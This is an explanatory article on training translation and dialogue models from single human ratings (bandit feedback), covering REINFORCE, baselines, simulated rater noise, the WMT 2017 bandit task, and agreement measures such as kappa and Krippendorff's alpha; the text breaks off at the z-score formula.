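# Learning from people's ratings of single outputs: how reliable the ratings are and what a model can learn from them

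## What is bandit feedback?

Bandit feedback is a score for the one output a system showed, without a correct answer or scores for other outputs it could have shown. Users give this feedback when they click the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply or rate a machine translation out of five stars. Companies with many users can collect such scores in large numbers for almost nothing, and researchers have spent about ten years trying to train translation and dialogue systems on them. This has turned out to be hard because each score covers a tiny part of what the system could have produced, people disagree about the scores, and someone who clicks two stars may be annoyed about something other than the text.

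### The model and its outputs

The systems in question are sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one sequence of words and produce another. In translation the input is a sentence in one language and the output is a sentence in another. In dialogue the input is the conversation so far and the output is the next reply. The model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens already in place. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole output. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, a short overview of the field, write it as

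$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *y<sub>j</sub>* its *j*-th token, *y<sub><j</sub>* the tokens before that one, and θ the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The probability distribution π is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward (a number that training is meant to increase) and changes its behaviour accordingly.

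The German clause "Ich hielt meinen üblichen Vortrag" means "I gave my usual talk". The verb *halten* can mean to hold or to give a talk, and with the preposition *für* it means to consider, so a model might well spread its probability over several translations. Suppose that after "I" it assigns a probability of 0.4 to "thought" and 0.3 to "gave", and that "my usual talk" is equally likely to follow either word. The wrong translation is then a third more likely than the right one. Training on scores is an attempt to move probability from the wrong translation to the right one.

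Bandit feedback is hard to learn from because there are so many possible outputs. The 2020 overview gives the example of a 30,000-token vocabulary and a 100-token output, which allows 30,000<sup>100</sup> different outputs, a number with 448 digits. Nearly all of these are gibberish and only a handful are acceptable translations, so no learner could find them by trying outputs at random and waiting for a good score. Researchers therefore start with a model that has already learned to translate tolerably from ordinary training data, and use the scores to improve it.

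### The protocol and its name

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. An input arrives.
2. The model produces one output.
3. A person scores that output.

The model may then change its parameters before the next input arrives. WMT (2017), the yearly machine translation conference, ran a competition on this protocol. According to the competition's description, the learner never receives the correct output or the score that a different output would have earned.

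Bandit feedback is named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine with a lever, so called because it takes people's money. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, William Thompson introduced the underlying problem in 1933, in an article about medical trials. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how animals and people learn and commissioned a machine with two arms, each paying out at random at a rate the player did not know. Suppose a player has pulled each arm five times, averaging $4 from the left and $2 from the right, and has ten pulls left. The left arm looks better, but after so few pulls, the right arm's lower average may be bad luck. The player can learn more about the right arm only by giving up pulls on the left. This is the choice between exploring and exploiting, and it arises because each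 pull reveals the payoff of only one arm.

Bandit feedback shows a learner only the result of the option it chose, while full feedback also shows how the other options would have turned out. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates full feedback with an investor who buys one stock each morning and in the evening can see the day's change for every stock on the market. A doctor gets only bandit feedback, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out, because the patient gets one treatment and nobody observes how the others would have worked.

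*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls feedback "partial" whenever the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, and the translation papers do the same. Slivkins uses the word only for cases between seeing that one payoff and seeing the payoff of every action, such as a shop that sells a song at one price and can infer that the same customer would also have bought it for less. The wider usage is the relevant one for translation and dialogue.

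The slot machine is an imperfect analogy for translation because a gambler can pull each of a few arms many times, while a translation system has more possible outputs than anyone could ever try, and a different set for every input. Learning is still possible because outputs share words. A low score for "I thought my usual talk" is weak evidence against every other output that translates *hielt* as "thought".

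### One sentence, five signals

People can give a model feedback on its translation in several ways, which differ in how much information they convey and how much work they take. The German clause above is the start of a sentence from a TED talk. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had two versions of a system translate it. One produced "I thought my usual talk", the other "I gave my usual talk".

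The most informative training signal is a reference, a correct translation that a person writes from scratch. It gives the right token at every position, and training can raise the probability of each. The translator doesn't work from the model's output, so the model's mistakes can't carry over into the reference. But writing one takes a skilled translator, and for many language pairs such translators are scarce or expensive.

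In a correction, which translators call a post-edit, someone repairs the machine's output, here by replacing "thought" with "gave". The model again receives a complete sentence to imitate. Correcting a translation takes less effort than writing a reference, but the effort is still considerable. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, had ten annotators, most of them translation students, work on English talks translated into German. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking the wrong words in it and required 42 more clicks and keystrokes. Corrections can also preserve the machine's errors. When the system turned the name of a piece of software, cadnano, into "Caboano", the annotator left the invented name in place.

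A star rating takes much less work. Someone who reads both languages gives "I thought my usual talk" two stars out of five, and the model receives only that number. It can't tell from the number that "thought" is the wrong word or that "gave" would be right. Training that uses the score in the simplest way assigns as much blame to "my usual talk" as to "thought". Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Having annotators mark the wrong words eases it but takes them somewhat more work.

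For a comparison, the person sees both translations and picks the better one. In the 2018 study, every rater chose the version with "gave". That choice shows which of the two outputs the model should make more probable, but not which difference between them mattered (the version with "thought" had also dropped a word at the end of the sentence). It also doesn't show whether the chosen translation is good, since people can prefer one bad translation to another. Comparisons require a second output, and someone who asked for one translation may not want to read two. They still fit the bandit protocol if the pair is treated as a single output, as in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016), because the person judges only one of the possible pairs.

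The last signal is a click. Suppose a website lists talks by their translated opening lines, and a visitor clicks on "I thought my usual talk". The click takes no extra effort, but its meaning is unclear. The visitor may have found the translation clear enough to be interesting, liked the picture of the speaker, or wondered what the line meant. A click is implicit feedback, which someone has to infer from behaviour, while ratings and comparisons are explicit. To use clicks, developers have to assume something about why people click, as Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) did in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* for shoppers searching on eBay.

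The best kind of feedback depends on how much effort people can spend giving it. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) trained a system to choose when to use each kind, based on the effort it required and how much it improved the translation model. In their experiments, the system learned to use a mixture of corrections, error markings and training on the model's own outputs.

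### Partial, noisy and biased

Bandit feedback has three faults that are easy to run together, and they call for different remedies.

Bandit feedback is partial because it covers only one output, however careful and honest the raters are. A hundred people could agree that "I thought my usual talk" deserves two stars, and the model would still have no direct information about "I held my usual lecture". The 2020 overview treats this as unavoidable in deployed systems, because users of a chatbot or a translation service react to the output they see and cannot be expected to grade a long list of alternatives.

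Feedback is noisy when repeated judgments of the same output vary. Carelessness is only one cause. In the 2018 rating study, the system translated the first sentence of a two-sentence German source perfectly ("Find out how you would survive.") but left out the second. Raters disagreed about this item more than about almost any other. The English looks fine unless the rater checks it against the German and sees that half the content is missing. Ratings of dialogue are likely to vary more, because a remark usually has many acceptable replies.

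Feedback is biased when the judgments err in one direction. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks everything the system produces is poor. The task can also bias judgments. Annotators in *Correct Me If You Can* left 26% of the sentences untouched when they had to mark errors, but only 0.3% when they had to write corrections. The researchers found that annotators writing corrections rewrote translations that were already adequate and fluent. Measuring quality by the amount of editing would have made the system look far worse than the markings suggested.

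Collecting more ratings of the same output reduces noise, because random errors tend to cancel in an average. It does not correct a bias that the raters share, and it makes the wrong average look more certain. The feedback also stays just as partial, because extra ratings of one output don't show how other outputs would have been rated. Nguyen and colleagues treat coarseness as a separate matter. A thumbs-up button records the same value for a passable translation and a superb one, even if the rater is consistent and fair.

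### What makes a rating good

Inter-rater reliability is how much different people agree about the same items, and intra-rater reliability is how much one person agrees with their own earlier ratings when they see the items again. Validity is whether the rating measures what it is supposed to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. If all raters look only at the English and give "Find out how you would survive." five stars, their reliability is perfect, but the ratings are worthless as a measure of accuracy. In the eBay study, the researchers could not rule out that shoppers' stars reflected the photograph or the product itself.

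In their 2018 study, Kreutzer and colleagues used "learnability" to mean how closely a second model can approximate human ratings after training on them, and apologized for stretching a technical term. This second model is called a reward model ("reward estimator" in the translation papers), and it is meant to score outputs that nobody has judged. The study also used "learnability" to cover how much the translation system itself improves.

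The 2018 study argues that reliable judgments are easier to learn from, but the connection is not strict. In *Correct Me If You Can*, the annotators agreed much less in their markings than in their corrections (0.20 against 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kreutzer and colleagues still improved a translation system with either kind of data.

Translation researchers have mostly used automatic scores, which compare a system's output with a reference translation, to judge whether the system improved. BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. It usually runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. TER, the translation edit rate, is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better.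 The output "I thought my usual talk" needs one edit to match the five-word reference "I gave my usual talk", so its TER is 20%.

Both scores are worse for a good translation that uses different words from the reference. "I delivered my customary lecture" would score badly against the same reference. In *Correct Me If You Can*, the human corrections raised BLEU by only 2.1 points and lowered TER by only 1 point, partly because the corrected sentences kept the machine's structure and word choice, which differed from the references. Those small changes seem worth remembering when a paper reports a gain of one BLEU point from a few hundred ratings.

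### From simulated users to preference training

Early work simulated users' ratings. In the 2016 experiments of Sokolov and colleagues, a program scored each output by comparing it with a reference that the learner never saw, and passed the score to the learner. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes that year's WMT competition, which worked in much the same way on a larger scale. Amazon and Heidelberg University ran a service for it that accepted one translation per source sentence and returned a number between 0 and 1. Such scores gave the learner only partial information, but they were far more consistent than people's ratings. Also in 2017, Nguyen and colleagues made the scores more like those of real raters by adding noise and skew.

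Two studies in 2018 introduced feedback from real people. One used star ratings and clicks that eBay had collected from its customers, and the other used ratings and comparisons from about thirty university students. Both also investigated the quality of the human judgments.

Training on comparisons developed alongside this. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences in 2017, Ziegler and colleagues applied this to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries in 2020. Developers of chat assistants later adopted it too. The 2020 overview objected that enthusiasm for comparisons was based largely on an old assumption that people find them easier than ratings, and that this line of work had not evaluated how reliable the comparisons were.

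## How does a model learn from one score, and how much noise can it stand?

A model learns from a score by making the output it just produced more or less probable, by an amount that depends on the score. Ronald Williams published the standard method, REINFORCE, in 1992. Over many outputs, its adjustments raise the average score, but a single adjustment often goes in the wrong direction, even if the rating is exact. Noise in the ratings makes this more common.

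### From a score to an update

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average score the model would earn on an input if it produced each output as often as its probability implies:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Here *R(y)* is the score a rater would give to output *y*. To raise *J*, training needs its gradient, the direction of change in θ that increases *J* fastest. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is the sum of *R(y)* ∇π(*y*|*x*) over every possible output. Nobody can rate them all. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

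$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

A single random draw is enough to estimate an average, if only roughly. So the model draws one output *ỹ*, a person scores it, and training changes the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R(\tilde{y})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

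The gradient of the log-probability is the direction that makes *ỹ* more probable. The score and the learning rate α, a small number, determine how far the update moves in that direction. (Statisticians call this gradient the "score function", which is unrelated to the rater's score.) The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average. The update doesn't require a formula for how the rater chose the score, so it works for both BLEU and a person's star rating.

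### An example with three translations

Suppose a model has only three translations for "Ich hielt meinen üblichen Vortrag", and one adjustable number for each, which determines its probability.

| Translation | Probability | Quality | Quality minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I held my usual talk" | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.02 |
| "I gave my usual talk" | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.22 |
| "I thought my usual talk" | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.38 |

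The average quality, weighted by probability, is 0.58. Training should move probability towards "gave", which is a better translation than "held". But the model produces "held" half the time, and when that output scores 0.6, the update makes "held" more probable. The number for "held" rises by 0.30 times the learning rate, and the number for "gave" falls by 0.18 times the learning rate. Even "thought" becomes more probable whenever the model produces it, because its score of 0.2 is positive.

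These mistakes cancel over many draws. The average change is +0.01 for "held", +0.066 for "gave" and −0.076 for "thought", as one would want. But a single update changes the number for "held" by +0.30, −0.40 or −0.10, depending on which translation the model drew. The standard deviation is 0.31, about thirty times the average change, so it would take about 950 rated outputs to shrink the random error in the average to 0.01, the size of the average change. This scatter, the variance of the gradient estimate, is a large part of why learning from single scores is slow.

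The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a typical score, from each score before the update. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline of 0.58 turns a score of 0.2 into −0.38, so the update makes "thought" less probable. The changes to "held" are now +0.01, −0.11 or +0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and about 110 rated outputs are enough where 950 were needed without the baseline.

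Now suppose the rater's scores vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 0.3. "Held" is only 0.02 better than average, so noise gives its update the wrong sign about 47% of the time. The figure is about 23% for "gave" and 10% for "thought". If the model learned from the average of several people's ratings of the same translation, it would need about five ratings to get the sign right 95% of the time for "gave", and about 600 for "held". The noise also typically makes the updates for "held" around ten times as large as they should be.

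Nobody knows the average quality of a model's translations of a given sentence, so Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, used the running average of all earlier scores instead. This is crude because sentences differ in difficulty, and a mediocre translation of an easy sentence can score above the average. Subtracting it from each score still lets the model learn to make bad outputs less likely, which is impossible when every score is positive.

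### Which word earned the score?

A real model doesn't have a separate number for each translation. It chooses one token at a time, and the log-probability of the output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The update therefore becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{j} \big(R(\tilde{y}) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_j \mid \tilde{y}_{<j}, x)$$

The same multiplier applies to every token, which is the credit assignment problem. A low rating caused by "thought" also lowers the probability of "My", "usual" and "talk". Those three words also appear in good translations, where the update raises their probability again, while the probability of "thought" keeps falling. Training eventually singles out the wrong word, but this takes many more ratings.

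Nguyen and colleagues sped this up with a second network, called a critic, which predicts the score of the finished translation from the source sentence and the words produced so far. For each word, training subtracts the critic's prediction just before that word from the actual score. In the example, a perfect critic would predict 0.58 after "I" and 0.2 after "I thought". If the actual score is 0.2, "thought" gets 0.2 − 0.58 = −0.38 and each of the remaining words gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Unlike a running average, a critic also takes the difficulty of the sentence into account.

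The critic has to learn from the same sparse scores, which limits how complex it can be. Nguyen and colleagues first tried a critic that predicts a separate value for every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results. That design had worked for Bahdanau and colleagues, who gave their critic reference translations and a reward after each word. When there is only one score at the end and 50,000 words to choose from, such a critic tends to overestimate the value of words the model rarely tries. The simpler critic predicts one value per position and needs fewer parameters.

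### Why training starts from a working model

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that a translation model with random parameters would never earn a score above zero. But a model can learn from scratch on smaller problems. In their work on stochastic structured prediction, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) trained a model to mark noun phrases in sentences, starting with all its parameters at zero. It reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.923, compared with 0.935 for training on the correct answers, but it took 7.5 million rounds of feedback.

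The starting model doesn't have to be very good. Nguyen and colleagues started with a model trained for only one pass over its data, and training it further on simulated ratings raised its average sentence-level BLEU on German from 19.2 to 26.2. On sentences outside the training data, the ratings raised ordinary BLEU by only 1.6 points, while a pass over reference translations of the same material raised it by 3.9.

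Starting from a trained model also has a drawback. The model puts most of its probability on a few words, so it mostly draws those words and gets few ratings for others. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities from a Transformer model. The reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for the other words in the initial top ten, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 updates, the best word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. In their real translation system, the correct word was outside the top three in about half of the cases where the first choice was wrong. They concluded that this kind of training is likely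 to help only a model that is already nearly right.

That conclusion seems too strong for training with a baseline. The rewards in the simulation were never negative, so common but mediocre words became more probable whenever the model drew them, just as "held" did above. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a baseline helped to move correct words out of the lowest ranks. Exploring more, by making the model's draws more random, also helped, but it lowered the BLEU score when the model was adapting to unfamiliar text, where less random draws raised the score.

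### What exact scores could achieve

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) introduced training on simulated ratings for the statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones. The method worked, but it learned slowly. In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues judged that it would need an impractical number of ratings from real users, and looked for a faster method.

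They took a French-to-English system trained on parliamentary debates and adapted it to news commentary. The system started at 26.5 BLEU, and training on references reached 28.3. Learning from single scores, as in the update above, reached 26.7 after 370,000 rounds. Learning from comparisons of two outputs reached 27.3 after 115,000. Another objective, which should have been the fastest according to standard theory, took 281,000 rounds to reach 27.1.

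In their companion paper on the theory, Sokolov and colleagues traced this to variance. The supposedly fast method divides each score by the probability of the output, so a tiny probability produces a huge update. The variance of its updates was several orders of magnitude larger than with the other methods. Learning from comparisons had the smallest variance, but the comparisons came from a program that never misjudged a pair, so the experiment doesn't show that people's comparisons would be as useful.

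In a 2017 paper, Kreutzer and colleagues applied the method to neural translation with recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. They again started with parliamentary debates and adapted the system to news commentary and TED talks. Training on simulated scores improved it by up to 4.08 BLEU on news and 5.89 on talks, with roughly one point of each gain coming from the baseline. The news gain was two-thirds of that from further training on references. The model also forgot less when it learned from scores, losing about 2 points on the original parliamentary text with the best learner, compared with more than 4 after training on news references.

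These gains are large, but the scores were exact and numerous. The best run on news used about 755,000 scores for 40,000 sentences, or roughly 19 different attempts at each sentence, and few users would be willing to rate that many.

The 2017 WMT competition allowed only one attempt per sentence. Sokolov and colleagues gave the competing systems 1,297,974 lines of German product descriptions from Amazon, one at a time and in a fixed order, and scored each English translation with sentence-level BLEU. The systems had trained mostly on news and parliamentary text. Amazon's editors had also rewritten many of the reference translations for shoppers. For "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" (burning time: at least 40 hours), the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time", so a literal translation earned a low score. The organizers ranked systems by total score, which the table shows as an average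 per sentence.

| System | Did it learn from the scores? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| German text copied unchanged | No | 0.050 |
| Statistical system | No | 0.177 |
| Best statistical learner | Yes | 0.174 |
| Neural system | No | 0.171 |
| Neural learner | Yes | 0.183 |
| Neural learner with a baseline | Yes | 0.164 |
| University of Maryland | Essentially no | 0.191 |
| Neural system trained on the shop's references | No | 0.601 |

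The winning team, from the University of Maryland, retrained its system on the older data that most resembled the shop's German text and made essentially no use of the scores. One neural learner did 7% better than the same system without learning. All the statistical learners did worse than the system they started from. So did the neural learner with a baseline, although a baseline had gained a point in the other experiments. The results have no error bars, so it's hard to know how meaningful that reversal is.

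The ranking is somewhat unfair to learners, which have to try uncertain translations to learn and lose points when these turn out badly. Sokolov and colleagues therefore also measured progress on a fixed set of sentences that they repeated at intervals. With over a million exact scores, the best learners improved slightly on average sentence-level BLEU, the score they were training on, and caught up with the static systems. The static systems stayed ahead throughout the competition on ordinary BLEU, which is computed over the whole set.

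Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the scores caused the gains at all. Training raised the BLEU of their German-to-English system from 30.31 to 30.73, but giving every output the same reward produced a comparable improvement. A constant reward carries no information, and its average update is zero for the same reason that a baseline's is. They suspected that training merely made likely words more likely.

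Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the test with Transformers. When they adapted a system to TED talks from other kinds of text, informative scores raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62, and adding a baseline raised it to 24.53. A constant reward added at most about 0.1 points. Training on references would have reached 29.38, so even with a baseline, single scores recovered less than half of the possible gain. When the system had already trained on the same talks, the best method gained only about half a point. This partly explains the earlier result, since the system had little left to learn from the scores.

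### Simulating an unreliable rater

All these experiments used exact scores. To find out what would happen with human scores, Nguyen and colleagues distorted the simulated ones in three ways, one for each fault they expected in human ratings. They treated sentence-level BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the true quality *s* and gave the model only the distorted score.

To imitate coarse rating scales, they rounded the score to one of *g* + 1 evenly spaced values:

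$$\text{pert}^{\text{gran}}(s; g) = \tfrac{1}{g}\,\text{round}(g s)$$

With *g* = 5, there are six possible ratings, and a score of 0.38 becomes 0.4. With *g* = 1, there are two, like a thumbs up or down, and 0.38 becomes 0. In the example above, a binary rater would give both "held" and "gave" a 1, so the model could learn only to avoid "thought".

For variance, they used a set of 7,200 translations from a WMT evaluation, each of which several workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had rated for adequacy on a scale from 0 to 100. They treated the average rating of each translation as the truth and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. People agreed about very good and very bad translations and disagreed about the rest. A translation with an average of 50 could easily get anything between 20 and 80. Two straight lines described the standard deviation reasonably well:

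$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ -0.67s + 67 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for a translation that averages 10, 33 for one that averages 50, and 13 for one that averages 80. The 0.3 in the example above is close to the human figure for a middling translation. The simulated rating was a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the true score, with variance λσ(*s*)². Setting λ to 1 reproduces the human variance, and other values scale it up or down.

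Skew was the simplest. They raised the score to a power ρ, so that

$$\text{pert}^{\text{skew}}(s; \rho) = s^{\rho}$$

Values of ρ above 1 make the rater harsh, and values below 1 make it generous. At ρ = 4, the harshest setting, a score of 0.3 shrinks to 0.008.

They trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems on transcripts of TED talks. The feedback stage used about 165,000 sentences with one rating each, and they repeated every experiment five times. With exact scores, average sentence-level BLEU rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. On separate test sentences, ordinary BLEU rose by 1.82 points for German and 0.86 for Chinese.

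Coarse ratings did little harm. Ratings with six or more levels gave the same gain as exact scores, so a five-star scale is just short of the point where the loss disappeared. Even binary ratings improved sentence-level BLEU by at least a point. Skewed ratings also kept at least 90% of the gain in most settings. Only the harshest setting hurt badly, cutting the Chinese gain by 35%.

Variance reduced the gain the most. The systems lost nothing at about 20% of the human variance, but at the full human level the gain fell by about 30% for both languages. At higher levels it fell quickly, though the systems still ended up better than they had started. Averaging independent ratings divides their variance by the number of raters, so getting down to 20% would take five people rating every translation. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether it would be better to collect those extra ratings on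 new sentences.

### Robust or fragile?

Nguyen and colleagues described their algorithm as robust to ratings modelled on human behaviour. Kreutzer and colleagues, in their 2020 overview, cited the same experiments to illustrate "how badly" translation systems handle human-level noise. The two descriptions are closer than they sound, because the same loss can look small in the final score and large as a share of the gain. With exact scores, the German system went from 38.3 to 41.1. A 30% smaller gain would leave it at about 40.2, less than a point lower, which looks robust. But the gain is the whole purpose of collecting ratings, so losing 30% of it is a large loss.

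It seems fair to call the system robust to this kind of noise, because it keeps 70% of its gain with a single erratic rater per sentence. But the simulation made the noise unusually easy to handle. The random error in each rating was independent of the others and averaged zero at every level of quality, so most of it cancelled out over 165,000 ratings.

Real raters can also share a bias, which doesn't average out across ratings. If they overlook omissions, as in "Find out how you would survive", their ratings push the model towards leaving things out. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that real noise probably depends on the sentence, but their simulation didn't model this.

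The result for skew is open to a similar objection. Raising every score to the same power never changes which of two translations has the higher score, so a model can still learn to prefer the better one. But Nguyen and colleagues noted that real non-experts tend to be either harsh or generous. If a model is trained on scores from both, a bad translation rated by a generous person can outscore a good one rated by a harsh person, so the skew adds noise.

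Another problem is that over 95% of the sentences in the feedback stage had already appeared, with their references, in the supervised training. The simulated ratings measured how close the system's translations were to those references. A system already trained on the references is more likely to sample translations close to them, and this kind of learning depends on sampling good translations. But users of a real translation service mostly submit sentences that were not in its training data.

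The overlap may also have had the opposite effect, by leaving the system less to learn. Another pass over the references raised sentence-level BLEU by only 0.07 points for German, so the system had already learned nearly all it could from them. The 2.82-point gain from ratings probably came in large part from adapting to sentence-level BLEU, which supervised training doesn't optimize directly. Noise had a similar effect on the test sentences, which did not overlap with the training data, so the result isn't just an artefact of memorization. Still, the 30% figure comes from a system improving its translations of sentences it had already trained on, so it is a poor guide to how much harm noise would do on new ones.

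The figure also assumes that a human rating and a BLEU score of the same size mean the same thing. The simulation took how much people disagreed when their ratings averaged 50 out of 100 and applied it to translations with a BLEU score of 0.5. A translation with that BLEU score may be excellent but worded differently from the reference, and people might agree about it almost completely. The simulation may have added too much noise for such translations. Only repeated ratings of the same translations can show how much real raters disagree and whether they disagree at random.

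## How is the reliability of human ratings measured?

Researchers measure reliability by collecting more than one rating of the same output, either from several people or from one person on two occasions. The raw differences between ratings are hard to interpret because people disagree for several reasons and even careless raters sometimes agree by chance.

### What goes into a rating

A simple model splits the rating that person *j* gives to translation *i* into four parts:

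$$r_{ij} = q_i + h_j + d_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the translation's true quality, and *h<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's habit, or how generous or harsh they usually are. The difficulty term *d<sub>i</sub>* is the error that a tricky translation causes in the average rater's score, and ε is random error, such as from a lapse of attention. The model is too simple, because some people use the whole scale while others stay near the middle, and some disagreements are real differences of taste.

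Even professionals differ a lot in how harshly they rate. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had six professional translators per language pair mark the errors in translations, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. In Chinese-to-English translation, the harshest rater gave an average of 6.27 points per segment (a sentence or short passage) and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six had rated about the same number of segments from each system.

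The translation "Find out how you would survive." is difficult to rate because it is fluent but leaves out half of its source. Suppose it deserves two stars, and half of the raters notice the omission and give it two, while the other half give it five. As more people rate it, the average approaches 3.5, which is 1.5 stars too high.

Averaging the ratings of *n* people reduces the variance due to chance to 1/*n* of its original size. The variance due to raters' habits shrinks in the same way if different people rate different translations, as the users of a website do. If the same people rate everything, their habits shift all the averages equally and don't affect the ranking. The error due to difficulty, however, stays at 1.5 stars with any number of raters.

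When one person rates the same translation twice, the rater's habits and the difficulty of the task are mostly the same both times, so the two ratings differ mainly by chance. People should therefore agree with themselves more than with others.

### Agreement beyond luck

The percentage of matching ratings can be very misleading. If two people each give a thumbs up to 90% of a chatbot's replies without reading them, they will still agree about 82% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this:

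$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Cohen's kappa is (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*)/(1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*), where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of items on which two raters agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. If two raters agree on 90% of replies and would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters and calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled answers.

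In its basic form, kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is reasonable for a thumbs up or down, but with star ratings, five against four is a much smaller disagreement than five against one. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the disagreement into account:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average distance between ratings of the same translation. The expected disagreement *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average distance between any two ratings in the data, whichever translations they belong to. If there are *n* ratings in total and translation *i* has *m<sub>i</sub>* of them, then

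$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i - 1}\sum_{j \neq k} \delta(r_{ij}, r_{ik}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \delta(r_a, r_b)$$

where *a* and *b* run over all the ratings. Translations with only one rating drop out. For star ratings, the usual distance δ is the squared difference, which gives "interval" alpha. For categories, δ is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. For ordered answers with no fixed spacing, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two. Alpha works with any number of raters and doesn't require everyone to rate everything, which makes it convenient for the patchy data that real studies produce.

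Suppose that two people rate five translations, and that rater B agrees with rater A about everything except how harsh to be.

| Translation | Rater A | Rater B | A, standardized | B, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −1.57 | −1.57 |

The two ratings of each translation differ by 1, so the observed disagreement is 1. The squared differences between all 45 pairs of the ten ratings add up to 129, so the expected disagreement is 129/45, or 2.87. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/2.87, about 0.65. Kappa would be −0.25, worse than chance, because the raters never choose the same number.

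Alpha also depends on which translations the raters see. Suppose the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of half a star. If the true quality of the translations varies with a standard deviation of one star, alpha is about 0.8. If it varies by only 0.3 stars, alpha falls to about 0.26, even though the raters are just as careful. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters are poor or that the translations are very similar in quality. This makes it risky to compare alpha across studies, particularly when one of them used much better translation systems.

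### Removing the raters' habits

The last two columns of the table show z-scores, which express each rating relative to that person's other ratings:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \bar{r}_j}{s_j}$$

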